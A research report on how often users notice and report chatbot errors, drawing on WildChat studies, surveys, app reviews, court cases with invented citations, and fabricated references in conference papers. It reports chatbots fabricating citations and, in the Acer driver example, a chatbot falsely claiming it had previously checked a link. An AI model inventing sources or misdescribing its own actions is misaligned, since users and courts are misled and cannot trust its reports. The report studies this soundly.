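The most common of the study's eight patterns were the walkaway, the silent mismatch and the confidence trap. None of the eight is specific to missing caveats or security flaws, so the study can't show how often users object to those.

Potts and Sudhof found that, among the ten most common subject areas, software development had the strongest association with visible failures. They suggest that many people who ask about code are experts, who can spot mistakes and tend to object to them. The association may be weaker than it looks, because their measure can exaggerate small differences, and subjects differed less in the plain percentages.

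This fits the prediction that users notice code that won't run more often than any other error. But the study doesn't separate crashes from other coding failures, and programmers may have more reason to report what they notice. The shop owner pastes Python's error message into the chat because that is the easiest way to get a working program, while someone who already knows that Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in chemistry gains little by correcting the chatbot.

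People sometimes object to false statements. In *I thought having a robot would make my life easier mister*, Erdal (2025) examined 24 WildChat conversations in which users recognised a factual error and pursued it over several messages. Some contradicted the chatbot from their own knowledge, while others tested it with questions they already knew the answer to. Erdal found the conversations by searching for complaints and for repeated apologies from the chatbot, so they can't be used to estimate how often people object. They do illustrate how much an objection can depend on knowing the subject.

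One user could tell that the chatbot was wrong without knowing the right answer. They asked for the page with drivers for an Acer laptop, and the chatbot gave them one wrong link after another until they gave up. A wrong link is easier to notice than most false statements because people click on links to use them. The chatbot also suggested that the link might have changed since it last checked, although it had never checked, so a user who believed it would have thought a made-up link was just outdated.

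### Why 79% is not a rate of undetected errors

A conversation record usually captures only the problems users report. Users who notice a problem may say nothing and fix it themselves, look elsewhere or start a new chat. The labelling model's instructions described the user in an invisible failure as leaving with "a false sense of success", but a missing reply can't show what the user believed. Even in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, which invited people to ask for changes, some who said they had noticed the planted fault left it uncorrected.

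About 63% of the WildChat conversations had a single turn, meaning that the user sent one message, got one answer and wrote nothing more. Such a conversation can't contain an objection to the answer. In longer conversations, 50% of failures were invisible. If all failures in single-turn conversations count as invisible, the share *s* of failures that came from them follows from the two percentages:

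*s* × 100% + (1 − *s*) × 50% = 79%, so *s* = 0.58

Of every 100 failures, 58 came from conversations that ended with the chatbot's first answer, and only 21 were invisible failures in longer conversations. The 50% figure is the more informative of the two, but it isn't a rate of undetected errors either, because the failure may have been in the last answer, which the user didn't reply to.

A failure is also different from an error. A chatbot that misreads a vague request can fail the user without writing anything false, and a conversation with serious errors can still count as a success. For example, an earlier version of the study had a category for conversations that achieved the user's goal despite some problems, and one example in that category was a business analysis with fabricated citations.

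The labels are uncertain. Potts and Sudhof use kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement, to report how well AI models agreed on them. Kappa was 0.70 for whether the user had corrected the chatbot and 0.49 for whether the chatbot had made a factual error. The labels are therefore more reliable for what users typed than for what the chatbot got wrong.

Changing the labelling method also changed the results greatly. The earlier version of the study, which used one model and a different set of rules, found failures in 18% of conversations, compared with 63% in the later version. The share of failures that were invisible was almost the same (78%), but users objected in about 4% of all conversations, compared with 13% in the later version. The walkaway, the most common pattern in the later version, made up 5.9% of failures in the earlier one. When AI models labelled walkaways from the transcripts alone,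 their agreement was little better than chance (a kappa of 0.16).

Users typed no objection to 79% of the failures that AI models identified. The share of all errors that users failed to notice could be much lower, because many may have noticed an error and not objected. It could also be higher for some types of error, because the labelling models will have overlooked errors too.

### Newer models

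The WildChat answers came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now very old, so Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 prompts from single-turn conversations and generated new answers with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 41.7% for the original answers to under 10% for the newer models. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible.

That last result was almost inevitable, because users never saw the new answers and so couldn't object to them. The test shows that newer models fail much less often on the same prompts, but not whether people notice the failures that remain.

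In the earlier version of the study, an AI model examined 1,044 failures and attributed 91% of them at least partly to the interaction, such as when the chatbot guesses what an unclear request means instead of asking. The paper estimated that 94% of these would persist with a more capable model. A later result casts doubt on that estimate, because the failure rate fell by more than three-quarters when newer models answered the 2,000 prompts.

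Sonnet 4.6 answered without asking a needed question in 21.7% of cases, down from 39.5% for the original answers, but it gave people more than they had asked for in 27.9%, up from 17.2%. Extra material can obscure an error, so the remaining failures may be harder to notice than the old ones.

### Skilled users object more

In a follow-up study, *A paradox of AI fluency*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) examined which users object. They drew about 27,000 WildChat conversations from May 2023 to July 2025, and an AI model rated the user's skill with AI in each one as high, moderate, low or minimal. For most of the analysis, they removed two large batches of conversations with near-identical prompts, which left about 21,000.

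| | Highest skill | Lowest skill |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with a failure | 64% | 24% |
| Failures that were visible | 59% | 12% |
| Failures that were invisible | 22% | 86% |
| Visible failures per 100 conversations | 38 | 3 |
| Invisible failures per 100 conversations | 14 | 21 |

The last two rows are the failure rates multiplied by the shares. The most skilled users had about 13 times as many visible failures as the least skilled, but only about a third fewer invisible ones. Skilled users also attempted harder tasks, with an average complexity of 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.5 for the least skilled, which probably explains much of their higher failure rate.

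The link between skill and visible failures doesn't show that learning to use AI makes people better at noticing its errors, because the model rated skill from the same conversations. It counted repeatedly refining the chatbot's work as a sign of skill and passively accepting answers as a sign of its absence, so a user who objected was more likely to get a high rating. Skill still predicted visible failures after Potts and Sudhof controlled for conversation length, task complexity and subject area, but these controls don't remove the circularity.

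The same analysis found that failures were less often visible in more complex tasks, other things being equal. This is consistent with users missing more when they know less about what a good answer looks like, but they may also have noticed problems that were too complicated to explain to the chatbot.

### Checking finished products

Users are also less likely to voice doubts when they ask Claude to make something, such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) is based on 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges. Claude produced something of this kind in 1,209 of them. In those conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal and 14.5 points more likely to specify a format, but 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. They also checked facts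 and pointed out missing context less often.

These figures cover only checks that users made in the chat. Anthropic points out that people may run code, test an app or show a draft to a colleague. Accuracy may also matter less for some products, such as a web page design. So the figures don't show that people notice fewer errors when a product looks finished.

Using a chatbot's answer also reveals some errors much better than others. If the shop owner runs the customer search instead of asking questions about it, the missing import is just as easy to notice. But printing a returns policy and putting it up in the shop won't reveal that it lacks an exception. So the drop in comments about missing context is probably more worrying than a similar drop in comments about broken code would be.

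Users who kept refining the work were 5.6 times as likely to question Claude's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context as users who accepted the first answer. Encouraging people to continue a conversation might lead them to find more errors, but people who already suspect an error also have more reason to continue.

### What users know that models miss

Users rarely report errors, which would matter less if AI models could find all their own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested whether models can do this, using 500 difficult prompts, mostly about code, mathematics and logic. They planted errors in good answers, such as a swapped name or a crucial omission, then asked two models to improve the answers with either no feedback or one of three kinds of simulated user feedback.

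| Feedback to the model | Larger model fixed the error | Smaller model fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 49% |
| The answer is wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What is wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even a bare statement that the answer was wrong helped. More specific feedback helped more, but only someone who has found the error can give it. Without feedback, the larger model fixed about 85% of both the omissions and the swapped names. That is much better than the AI judges did in Fox and colleagues' tests of medical notes, perhaps because the prompts here often made clear what a correct answer needed. For example, if a database command should delete only inactive accounts, it looks wrong without that condition, but a medical note that fails to mention an allergy may look complete.

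The researchers also tested 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations. The larger model resolved the user's complaint in 89% of cases when it saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For the smaller model, the figures were 53% and 26%. These results are weaker evidence because an AI judge decided whether each new answer dealt with the complaint, and its decisions agreed poorly with a human's (kappa 0.24, compared with 0.81 for the planted errors). A model that has read a complaint can also satisfy it even if the user was mistaken.

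Many objections concern personal preferences rather than errors. An AI model judged that only 47.9% of the complaints and requests for clarification would apply to anyone asking the same question. The rest were more personal, such as when someone asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan. Counts of visible failures may include many such cases.

AI judges also had trouble recognising corrections that models couldn't make on their own. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the cases where the larger model fixed the problem only when given feedback, and asked a stronger model to compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. It preferred the corrected answer in about 55% of the cases with planted errors and 34% of those with real errors. Otherwise, it chose the uncorrected answer or called a tie.

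Studies that use AI models to label conversations can find many errors that users never mention, but they are likely to miss some that only a knowledgeable user would catch. This is also a reason to be cautious about the failure rates of under 10% for newer models, since Claude Opus 4.6 labelled answers that included its own.

### How counts of reports mislead

The number of reports a company receives about a type of error depends on three things:

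reports = errors × chance of noticing × chance of reporting once noticed

To estimate the number of errors, a company has to divide the number of reports by the product of the two chances. In an invented example, the maker of an AI coding assistant receives 200 reports of crashes in a month but only 10 of security flaws, so crashes look 20 times as common.

Suppose users report 200 crashes and 10 security flaws. If they notice 80% of crashes and report a quarter of those, they report 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20 of all crashes, so the 200 reports imply 200 ÷ 0.20 = 1,000 crashes. If they notice 5% of security flaws and report a tenth of those, they report 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 of all flaws, so the 10 reports imply 10 ÷ 0.005 = 2,000 flaws. Security flaws would then be twice as common as crashes, even though users reported crashes 20 times as often.

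But the second estimate depends on a very small number that the company can hardly know:

| Combined chance of a report | Estimated security flaws |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 5,000 |
| 0.005 | 2,000 |
| 0.010 | 1,000 |
| 0.020 | 500 |

If the true chance is 0.010 instead of 0.005, security flaws and crashes are equally common. If it is 0.020, crashes are twice as common. An error of half a percentage point can therefore halve the estimate for security flaws, but it would change the estimate for crashes by less than 3%, because 0.195 and 0.205 are both close to 0.20.

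Luck also matters when reports are rare. Even if there really are 2,000 flaws and each has a 0.005 chance of being reported, the company could easily get anywhere from 4 to 16 reports, so its estimates would range from 800 to 3,200 flaws. With 200 flaws, there would be a 37% chance of getting no reports, and the company might then conclude that it had no security problem.

The company could measure the chance that a user reports a flaw by planting harmless flaws in test programs and counting the reports. But if that chance is 0.005, it would need to plant about 2,000 flaws to expect ten reports. Paying experts to review a random sample of programs would probably be a better use of its money, because their review doesn't depend on what users notice.

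The formula also assumes that every report is correct and describes a different error. If half of the reports of security flaws were false alarms, the estimate would be half as large. Reports are still useful. A rise in crash reports after an update is good evidence that something broke, if users' habits haven't changed. But comparing different types of error requires separate evidence about how likely people are to notice and report each type.

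### Accuracy tests based on user complaints

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an accuracy test based on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often because it made more claims per response. The second figure is more relevant to ordinary users, who have to find any wrong claim among the correct ones.

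OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports two measures from the same kind of test: whether the model makes any factual error, and whether it repeats the specific error that the user flagged. Astra did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on both. The first measure is valuable because it can include errors that the original user overlooked.

OpenAI warns that the error rates in this test are much higher than in normal use, because users had flagged these conversations for factual errors. The sample therefore probably includes few conversations whose only fault was insecure code or a missing warning. It also leaves out conversations in which nobody noticed or reported a problem, such as one where the user never looked up an invented citation.

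A model could therefore improve on such a test while becoming less accurate overall. Suppose an old model makes 100 errors that users tend to flag and 100 that they don't, while its successor makes 50 of the first kind and 200 of the second. A test that checks only for the first kind would show 50% fewer errors, even though the total has risen from 200 to 250. There is no evidence that this has happened with OpenAI's models, but the test would be poorly suited to detecting it.

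Testing a model on ordinary conversations avoids this problem. An older chart, OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, gives the share of responses with at least one major incorrect claim. It was 4.8% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 22.0% for an earlier reasoning model, o3. Such a sample can include errors that no user flagged, although graders still have to find them. Counting incorrect claims can also miss an omitted caveat, because every claim in the answer may be true.

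## Surveys and app reviews: which errors people say they notice

People don't always tell a chatbot when they notice its errors, but they may remember those errors when a researcher asks. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues conducted a survey in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026), using a sample of 1,503 people that matched the US population in age, income and other respects. The questions covered all generative AI, including image generators as well as chatbots. Of the respondents, 70% said these tools make mistakes at least sometimes, 18% said rarely and 2% said never.

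Respondents also rated how often five kinds of mistake happen. The top two were getting facts wrong and saying things experts wouldn't agree with, and 21% said each happens often. Only 11% said typos and grammatical errors happen often, and 30% said they never happen. The other two kinds were making up things that don't exist and not following instructions. For all five, a majority said the mistake happens often or sometimes.

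These ratings measure what people believe, which may have little to do with the errors they have noticed. Some 37% of the sample didn't use generative AI at all, yet users and non-users didn't differ significantly in how often they thought it made mistakes. But people who were very or extremely concerned about AI had about 4.6 times the odds of saying that it makes mistakes often or very often, compared with people who weren't concerned. Some may have become concerned after noticing errors, but others could have formed both opinions from the news.

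Errors that are easy to notice can also get low ratings. Anyone who can spell can spot many typos, but respondents rated them as infrequent, probably because chatbots rarely make them.

The list itself may also have suggested answers to respondents. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 960 people in the US. According to Kelley and colleagues, when those people evaluated fictional scenarios, 27% mentioned failures such as hallucinations and 28% mentioned low-quality output. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but people seem less likely to think of an error themselves than to agree that it happens.

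### When people say they check

Kelley and colleagues also asked people to describe in their own words whether, why and how they check AI results. Of the 890 who gave relevant answers, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did, and 24% said they checked rarely or never. A quarter described comparing results with other sources, such as websites found through a search engine. Eleven percent said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted what they already knew. The last two figures are probably too low, because people who wrote only "yes" may also do these things.

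People report checking more when a survey gives them boxes to tick. In a survey for *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% said they always verified factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. Experience of mathematical errors and invented references most often prompted them to check.

These answers are hard to reconcile with Ding and colleagues' experiment, in which people rarely looked at citations. Those participants may have checked in other ways, but people also tend to remember the times they were careful, and few like to admit that they weren't.

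Checking only when something looks wrong has a particular weakness. Kelley and colleagues point out that it may lead people to skip the check when an answer contains only errors that are difficult to detect. Suppose that a quick search exposes 95% of absurd numbers and 95% of invented citations, but 60% of the numbers look suspicious and only 5% of the citations do. Two users with different habits would then catch these shares of the errors:

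| Habit | Absurd numbers caught | Invented citations caught |
|---|---|---|
| Check only what looks suspicious | 0.60 × 0.95 = 57% | 0.05 × 0.95 = about 5% |
| Check one answer in four at random | 0.25 × 0.95 = about 24% | 0.25 × 0.95 = about 24% |

The numbers are invented. For someone who waits for a warning sign, the ease of the search hardly matters if the citation looks normal.

In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), people with little experience of making charts used ChatGPT to produce them and tended to respond only after something appeared to go wrong. One participant praised a chart as clear and easy to understand and reported high trust in ChatGPT, although that person's charts averaged 2.4 design flaws.

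Some people decide whether to check an answer based on how well they know the subject. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents said they might skip checking an answer on a familiar subject because they trusted themselves to recognise inaccurate information. That is reasonable for many false statements but works less well for outdated facts.

### Errors that people remember meeting

Zhan, Xu and colleagues, in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, asked people about errors they had met themselves. "Banal deception" here means that ChatGPT gives false, inaccurate or misleading information without any intention to deceive. The researchers surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in the UK and the US, who could choose more than one type of error from a list:

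| Type of error | People who said they had met it |
|---|---|
| Oversimplified answer | 118 (54%) |
| Outdated information | 104 (47%) |
| Factual inaccuracy | 87 (40%) |
| Misleading implication | 59 (27%) |
| Fabricated story | 36 (16%) |

Only people who had already encountered a deceptive answer could take part, so the percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general. The screening also excluded anyone who had never noticed an error, probably including some of the people who miss the most errors.

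Early in 2024, the researchers interviewed 12 of the participants. Several said that the most troublesome answers were partly right. A marketing manager had asked for a list of leading thinkers in the industry and got a mix of real and invented people. A user who recognised two or three of the real names might have trusted the rest.

The interviews also show that the choice of error categories matters. One man said he never got ChatGPT's code to run, and the researchers filed this under factual inaccuracies. The survey had no separate category for code that will not run, which is in theory the easiest error to notice.

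### Complaints in app reviews

People who write app reviews choose what to complain about, so researchers can't suggest answers to them. For *My AI is Lying to Me* (2025), Massenon, Gambo and colleagues collected about 3 million reviews of 90 apps with AI features, written between 2022 and 2024. They kept the roughly 20,000 that contained both an AI-related word such as "chatbot" and a phrase such as "wrong info", "makes no sense" or "made up". Two researchers read 1,000 of these and agreed that 350 clearly reported a hallucination, which the study defines broadly enough to include nonsense and malformed pictures.

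Factual errors accounted for 38% of the 350 reports. One reviewer complained of an AI travel guide that called Paris the capital of England. Another 25% described nonsensical or irrelevant output, such as a list of farm animals in reply to a request for a science fiction plot, and 15% described invented information. The remaining 22% covered contradictions, sudden changes of tone, endless repetition and faulty images, such as an avatar with three hands.

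The paper also estimates that 1.75% of the 20,000 reviews report a hallucination, but this divides the 350 confirmed reports by all 20,000 reviews, and nobody read the other 19,000. According to one passage, the 1,000 reviews that were read were a random sample, in which case the best estimate would be 35%, or about 7,000 reviews. According to another, they were the 1,000 most promising candidates, in which case the share lies somewhere between 1.75% and 35%.

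The search terms also affect the order of the error types. The paper's list has phrases for false, nonsensical, invented and contradictory output, but none for outdated or missing information. A review with the words "still thinks it's 2021" would have passed the filter only if it also contained one of the listed phrases. Complaints about crashes didn't count as hallucinations, however common they were.

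Reviews also over-represent errors that annoy people. Reviews that reported a hallucination averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI features. A user may not bother to report a slightly wrong date, but has a reason to warn others about gibberish from a paid app.

Reddit discussions show a similar but less specific pattern. Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI*, used an AI model to classify the risks that people described in posts and comments about seven chatbots. Problems with validity and reliability were the most common, but that category covers almost any failure to do the job properly, so the result doesn't show which types of error within it were reported most often.

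### Three different orders

The three main sources disagree about which errors come first, largely because they offered people different choices and measured different things.

| Error type | Kelley and colleagues: people who think it happens often | Zhan and colleagues: people who have met it | Massenon and colleagues: share of complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement | 21% | 40% | 38% |
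| Invented information | No exact figure | 16% | 15% |
| Garbled or off-instruction text | 11% for typos | Not on the list | 25% for nonsensical or irrelevant output |
| Outdated fact | Not on the list | 47% | No category |
| Missing information | Not on the list | 54% for oversimplified answers | No category |
| Code that will not run | Not on the list | Not on the list | No category |
| Security flaw | Not on the list | Not on the list | No category |

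The clearest agreement between Zhan and colleagues' survey and the app reviews is that people report false statements more than twice as often as invented information. This only weakly supports the prediction that false statements are easier to notice than invented citations, because chatbots may make more false statements. "Invented information" also covers far more than citations, and a user who finds that a cited article doesn't exist might describe it as wrong information.

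Oversimplified answers ranked first in Zhan and colleagues' survey, but the examples interviewees gave were obviously thin. One person had received "yes or no or very little information", and a lecturer had asked for the content of a lecture and hadn't got it. The ranking therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the prediction that people rarely notice omissions. The answer the curtain buyer received reads as complete even though it leaves out the exception for made-to-measure goods, so the buyer would have no reason to tick "oversimplified" until the seller refused the refund.

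### Errors that nobody remembers

Surveys and app reviews can rank the errors that people remember, but they omit errors that people never recognised. A survey of shop owners who use chatbots for programming would turn up many reports of missing imports but hardly any of database queries open to attack, except from owners whose shops had been attacked.

In October 2026, *When Should I Trust This?* reported a survey in which 81% of people said they had come across inaccurate information from a chatbot in the previous 30 days. The others may have received only accurate answers or may have believed some inaccurate ones, and their replies would be the same in either case. In the same survey, 95.4% were at least somewhat confident that they could judge the accuracy of AI output. Everyday use gives them little reason to doubt this ability, because each error they catch seems to confirm it and they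 don't know about the ones they miss.

The same gap can make people check less over time. One of Kelley and colleagues' respondents used to check AI results but had grown more trusting with longer use. That is sensible if the results were accurate, but the tools will also seem reliable to a user who accepts every wrong answer.

Asking whether people have *ever* met an error distorts the order further, because frequent errors have more chances to be noticed. If a user receives 50 outdated facts in six months and has a 2% chance of recognising each one, the chance of recognising at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the same user receives five invented citations and has a 10% chance of recognising each, that chance is 1 − 0.90⁵, or about 41%. A survey of many such users would put outdated facts well ahead, even though each invented citation was five times as likely to be noticed.

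### Why outdated information ranks high

The 47% for outdated information in Zhan and colleagues' survey may partly reflect how often chatbots give it. Another part probably comes from users who already knew the newer fact. People often ask about things they follow closely, such as their football team or their own industry, so they can easily tell when a chatbot's information is a year old.

Users can also discover an error later without checking the answer themselves. If a chatbot gives someone last year's passport fee, the clerk at the counter will tell them the right amount. In a survey months later, this latent error looks the same as one the user noticed at once.

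The most important reason may be that many of these users were describing an obvious limitation rather than a hidden error. One interviewee said that ChatGPT "can only give information up to 2021", and another called it clueless about anything recent. At the time, ChatGPT often told users that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. The survey's "outdated information" category included both obvious limitations, such as a chatbot admitting that it can't discuss last month's election, and errors that users can't see, such as a chatbot confidently giving an old passport fee.

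Many chatbots can now search the web, so users should run into the obvious limitation less often, but an outdated fee copied from an old web page would be no easier to notice. If researchers repeated the survey today, outdated information could rank lower among the errors people report even if they were overlooking just as many outdated facts. Audits that compare chatbots' answers with current facts are therefore a better test.

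## Court cases and news audits: invented citations and outdated facts

Surveys leave out errors that nobody recognised, but court records and audits include some of them because a judge, an opponent or an auditor later compared the text with its sources. These records are most useful for studying invented citations and outdated facts. A short search can often expose such errors, yet they still end up in court filings, research papers and chatbots' answers about the news.

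### A judge looks up a case

In the insurance dispute *Lacey v. State Farm*, a retired judge, Michael Wilner, almost relied on an invented citation. The US District Court for the Central District of California had appointed him to settle a disagreement over which internal documents the insurer could keep secret, and in April 2025 he asked both sides for a short extra brief. His orders, in the court's 2025 records, describe the events almost hour by hour.

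A lawyer for the policyholder used AI tools to write an outline and sent it to colleagues at a second law firm. They didn't know that AI had produced the legal research in it, and they copied the research into the brief. Apparently nobody at either firm checked the citations. The rest happened on 14 April:

1. At about noon, Wilner received the ten-page brief. He was persuaded, or at least intrigued, by the decisions it cited, so he went to the legal database Westlaw to read them.
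2. One was *Booth v. Allstate*, supposedly a California decision from 1989. He searched for the volume and page number, then for the names of the parties, and found nothing. Another, *National Steel Products*, was a real decision, but the long passage quoted from it did not appear in the text.
3. At about 4 pm, he emailed the lawyers to say that he couldn't find either item.
4. At about 6 pm, they sent a new version without the two items. An associate wrote that they had been "inadvertently included". About six other AI errors were still in the brief.

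Wilner learned about the other errors only after ordering the lawyers to explain themselves under oath and review every citation. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and at least two of the cited cases didn't exist. He threw out the briefs, refused the policyholder's requests for the documents, and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

Nothing in the brief looked wrong to Wilner. He discovered that the case was invented when he looked it up to read more, because it seemed useful. He acknowledged that it might have ended up in his ruling if he had trusted the brief's one-line description. The lawyers had a specific warning and could run the same kind of search, but they removed only the two errors he had named.

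Both sides filed at the same time, so the insurer's lawyers could not use their brief to expose the fake case. In other cases, opponents do find fake citations. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the best-known example, opposing lawyers and the court challenged at least six invented decisions in 2023. The lawyers who had cited them then supplied what they said were copies, but ChatGPT had written those too.

Opposing lawyers can also miss invented material, even though they have a strong reason to look for it. In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a 2025 appeal described by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court discovered this itself, and the opposing lawyers apparently learned of it only when the court demanded an explanation. The court refused to award them their legal fees.

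### Three ways a citation can be wrong

The brief in *Lacey* cited a case that didn't exist and attributed invented words to a real one. A citation can also point to a real source but get its details wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an analysis of research papers on computing education, includes a reference with the title and venue of a real paper, but the listed authors, all prominent in the field, didn't write it.

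| Fault | Example | What a search for the title brings up | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The source does not exist | *Booth v. Allstate* | Nothing | Search |
| The source is real, but its details are wrong | The computing education paper with the wrong authors | The real paper | Search, then compare the details |
| The source is real but does not support the claim | *National Steel Products* and its invented passage | The real decision | Search, open the source and read it |

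A nonexistent source is the easiest to catch, because a search won't find it. Wrong details about a real source are harder to catch, since a reader who sees the right title at the top of the results has little reason to go on and compare the authors.

Matching a citation to a library record doesn't show that the source supports the claim. To check that, the reader has to get the text, which may be behind a paywall, then find the relevant part and understand it. An invented quotation is the easiest of these errors to detect, because the reader can search the document for the exact words. To check a paraphrase, the reader may have to read the whole document.

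In the revised *Lacey* brief, the lawyers kept a sentence about how California courts treat insurers' claims of secrecy, but replaced the invented *Booth* case with a real decision from the Supreme Court of Arizona. Wilner noted that the Arizona ruling might have relied partly on California law, so even a reader who noticed that the case came from another state would have had to study it to know whether the citation was fair.

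This order applies only to people who check sources, since readers who never look at a source will miss all three faults equally often. The order also has little to do with harm. Wilner considered wrong page numbers among the milder errors, since a reader can still find the case, while an unsupported claim can mislead even someone who has confirmed that the source exists.

A search can fail even when the source is real, because some sources are not online and authors sometimes mistype references, as they did long before chatbots existed. *Testing Our Foundations* began with 464 candidate references and confirmed only 30 as invented after cautious manual checks. A user who treated every failed search as proof of invention could therefore raise many false alarms.

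Fabricated citations were also the most common error in court records, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which examined incidents up to mid-December 2025. Other frequent errors included misrepresented precedents and false quotations. Chatbots may invent citations more often than they make the other two errors, but the same ranking would result if all three were equally common and courts caught nonexistent cases more easily.

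Chatbots and research tools that look up documents before answering should invent fewer sources, because they have real ones to cite, but they can still misdescribe those sources. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools of this type hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. As invented sources become rarer, a larger share of the remaining citation errors will probably be ones that users can't detect by searching for a title.

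### What the count of court cases leaves out

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). These people are similar to the ordinary users in this report but have more at stake than most.

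A former restaurant owner in the UK challenged a tax decision without a lawyer. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that his AI-written documents contained both invented cases and real cases that did not support his arguments. The tribunal found that he hadn't checked the documents before sending them. The judge sympathised with him and understood why someone in his position might think AI could help.

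The large number of such people in the database doesn't show that they miss more invented citations than lawyers do. Comparing the two groups would require knowing how many AI-written documents each files. Lawyers may also catch some invented cases before filing, so those never reach a court.

The quarterly count fell during 2026, from 462 cases in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the fourth by 23 November. Charlotin attributes this largely to better AI models and tools. That is plausible, but the latest quarters are probably incomplete. The 17 May copy of *AI Hallucination Cases* listed 1,455 cases, and Charlotin added 879 over the next six months. If the second quarter's cases were spread evenly, about 700 of the additions were new decisions and the other 175 or so were older ones he found late. Late additions could shrink the apparent decline, although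 it would take many to erase the drop in the fourth quarter.

Charlotin also told Robert that there aren't that many cases, all things considered, which is reasonable if he means cases that courts have written about. But the database leaves out mere allegations and, with some exceptions, includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It therefore misses invented cases that nobody looked up and those that a judge noticed but ignored without comment.

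Other counts use different rules. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), run by a barrister, reached 100 cases in October 2026, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones. A fictitious citation doesn't always change a case's result. In November 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (Rose, 2026) reported that public prosecutors in England had again cited a case that didn't exist. The court called this "unsatisfactory" but decided it made no difference to the outcome.

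So the database shows that people fail to notice invented citations in their own filings, including many people who had a lot to lose. We can't calculate a detection rate from it, because nobody knows how many invented citations courts and opponents have missed. Courts probably miss fewer than most readers do, since checking the other side's citations is part of a lawyer's job.

### Invented references in reviewed papers

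Peer reviewers know the field but rarely read a paper mainly to check its references, so peer review is a fair test of how often experts notice invented citations while reading for another purpose.

In December 2025, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, presented 5,290 accepted papers, each reviewed by three to five experts. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), at least 53 of them, about 1%, cited sources that don't exist. Some submissions to another AI conference, ICLR 2026, also contained invented references, and reviewers had rated some of those papers 8 out of 10.

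Invented citations appeared in the 53 NeurIPS papers despite 159 to 265 reviews, at three to five reviewers per paper. A few reviewers may have noticed one and thought it too minor to mention. Authors may also have added some references after the review, while preparing the final version. The count excludes papers whose invented references led to a correction or a rejection, so the share of invented references that reviewers catch remains unknown.

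Other fields have the same problem:

| Where | Invented references |
|---|---|
| Three language technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP), 2024 and 2025 | Nearly 300 papers with at least one, half of them at EMNLP 2025 |
| A computing education conference (SIGCSE TS) | 3 references in the 2025 proceedings, 17 in the 2026 proceedings |
| Four large collections of research papers | At least 146,932 references in 2025 |

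The language technology figures come from *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026), which included workshop papers. Workshop papers often get lighter review, but more than 100 of the affected papers at EMNLP 2025 were in the main conference or its companion volume, so lighter review can't explain the whole problem. The computing education figures come from *Testing Our Foundations*.

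The last row comes from by far the largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026), which checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and found a sharp rise in nonexistent ones after language models came into wide use. The rise was especially large in fields that had adopted AI quickly and in papers whose wording suggested AI assistance. This supports the view that chatbots caused most of the rise, since ordinary typing errors would not have followed the same pattern. Preprint moderators and journals removed only a fraction of the invented references.

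The researchers who wrote these papers are a better guide to ordinary use than the reviewers, because they had chosen to rely on the references and most could have searched for a title in seconds. A familiar name may also reassure a researcher who knows the field well. Yin found that invented references disproportionately credited already prominent scholars, whose names probably make a reference look more believable.

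### How often people open the sources

Readers can catch an invented citation only if they look at it. The polling organisation Pew Research Center collected related evidence in March 2025 by recording the web browsing of 900 US adults, with their permission. Its report, *Google users are less likely to click on links*, covers the AI-written summaries that appear above many Google results. Participants made 68,879 different searches, and 12,593 of them (18%) produced a summary, according to TechSpot's *Google's AI Overviews cut link clicks by almost 50%*.

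| What people clicked on | Share of visits to a results page |
|---|---|
| A link inside the AI summary | 1% |
| An ordinary result, when there was a summary | 8% |
| An ordinary result, when there was no summary | 15% |

These percentages, from PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, do not show that the summaries caused people to click half as often. Google shows summaries more often for some searches than others, and a question with a short answer may lead to few clicks even without a summary.

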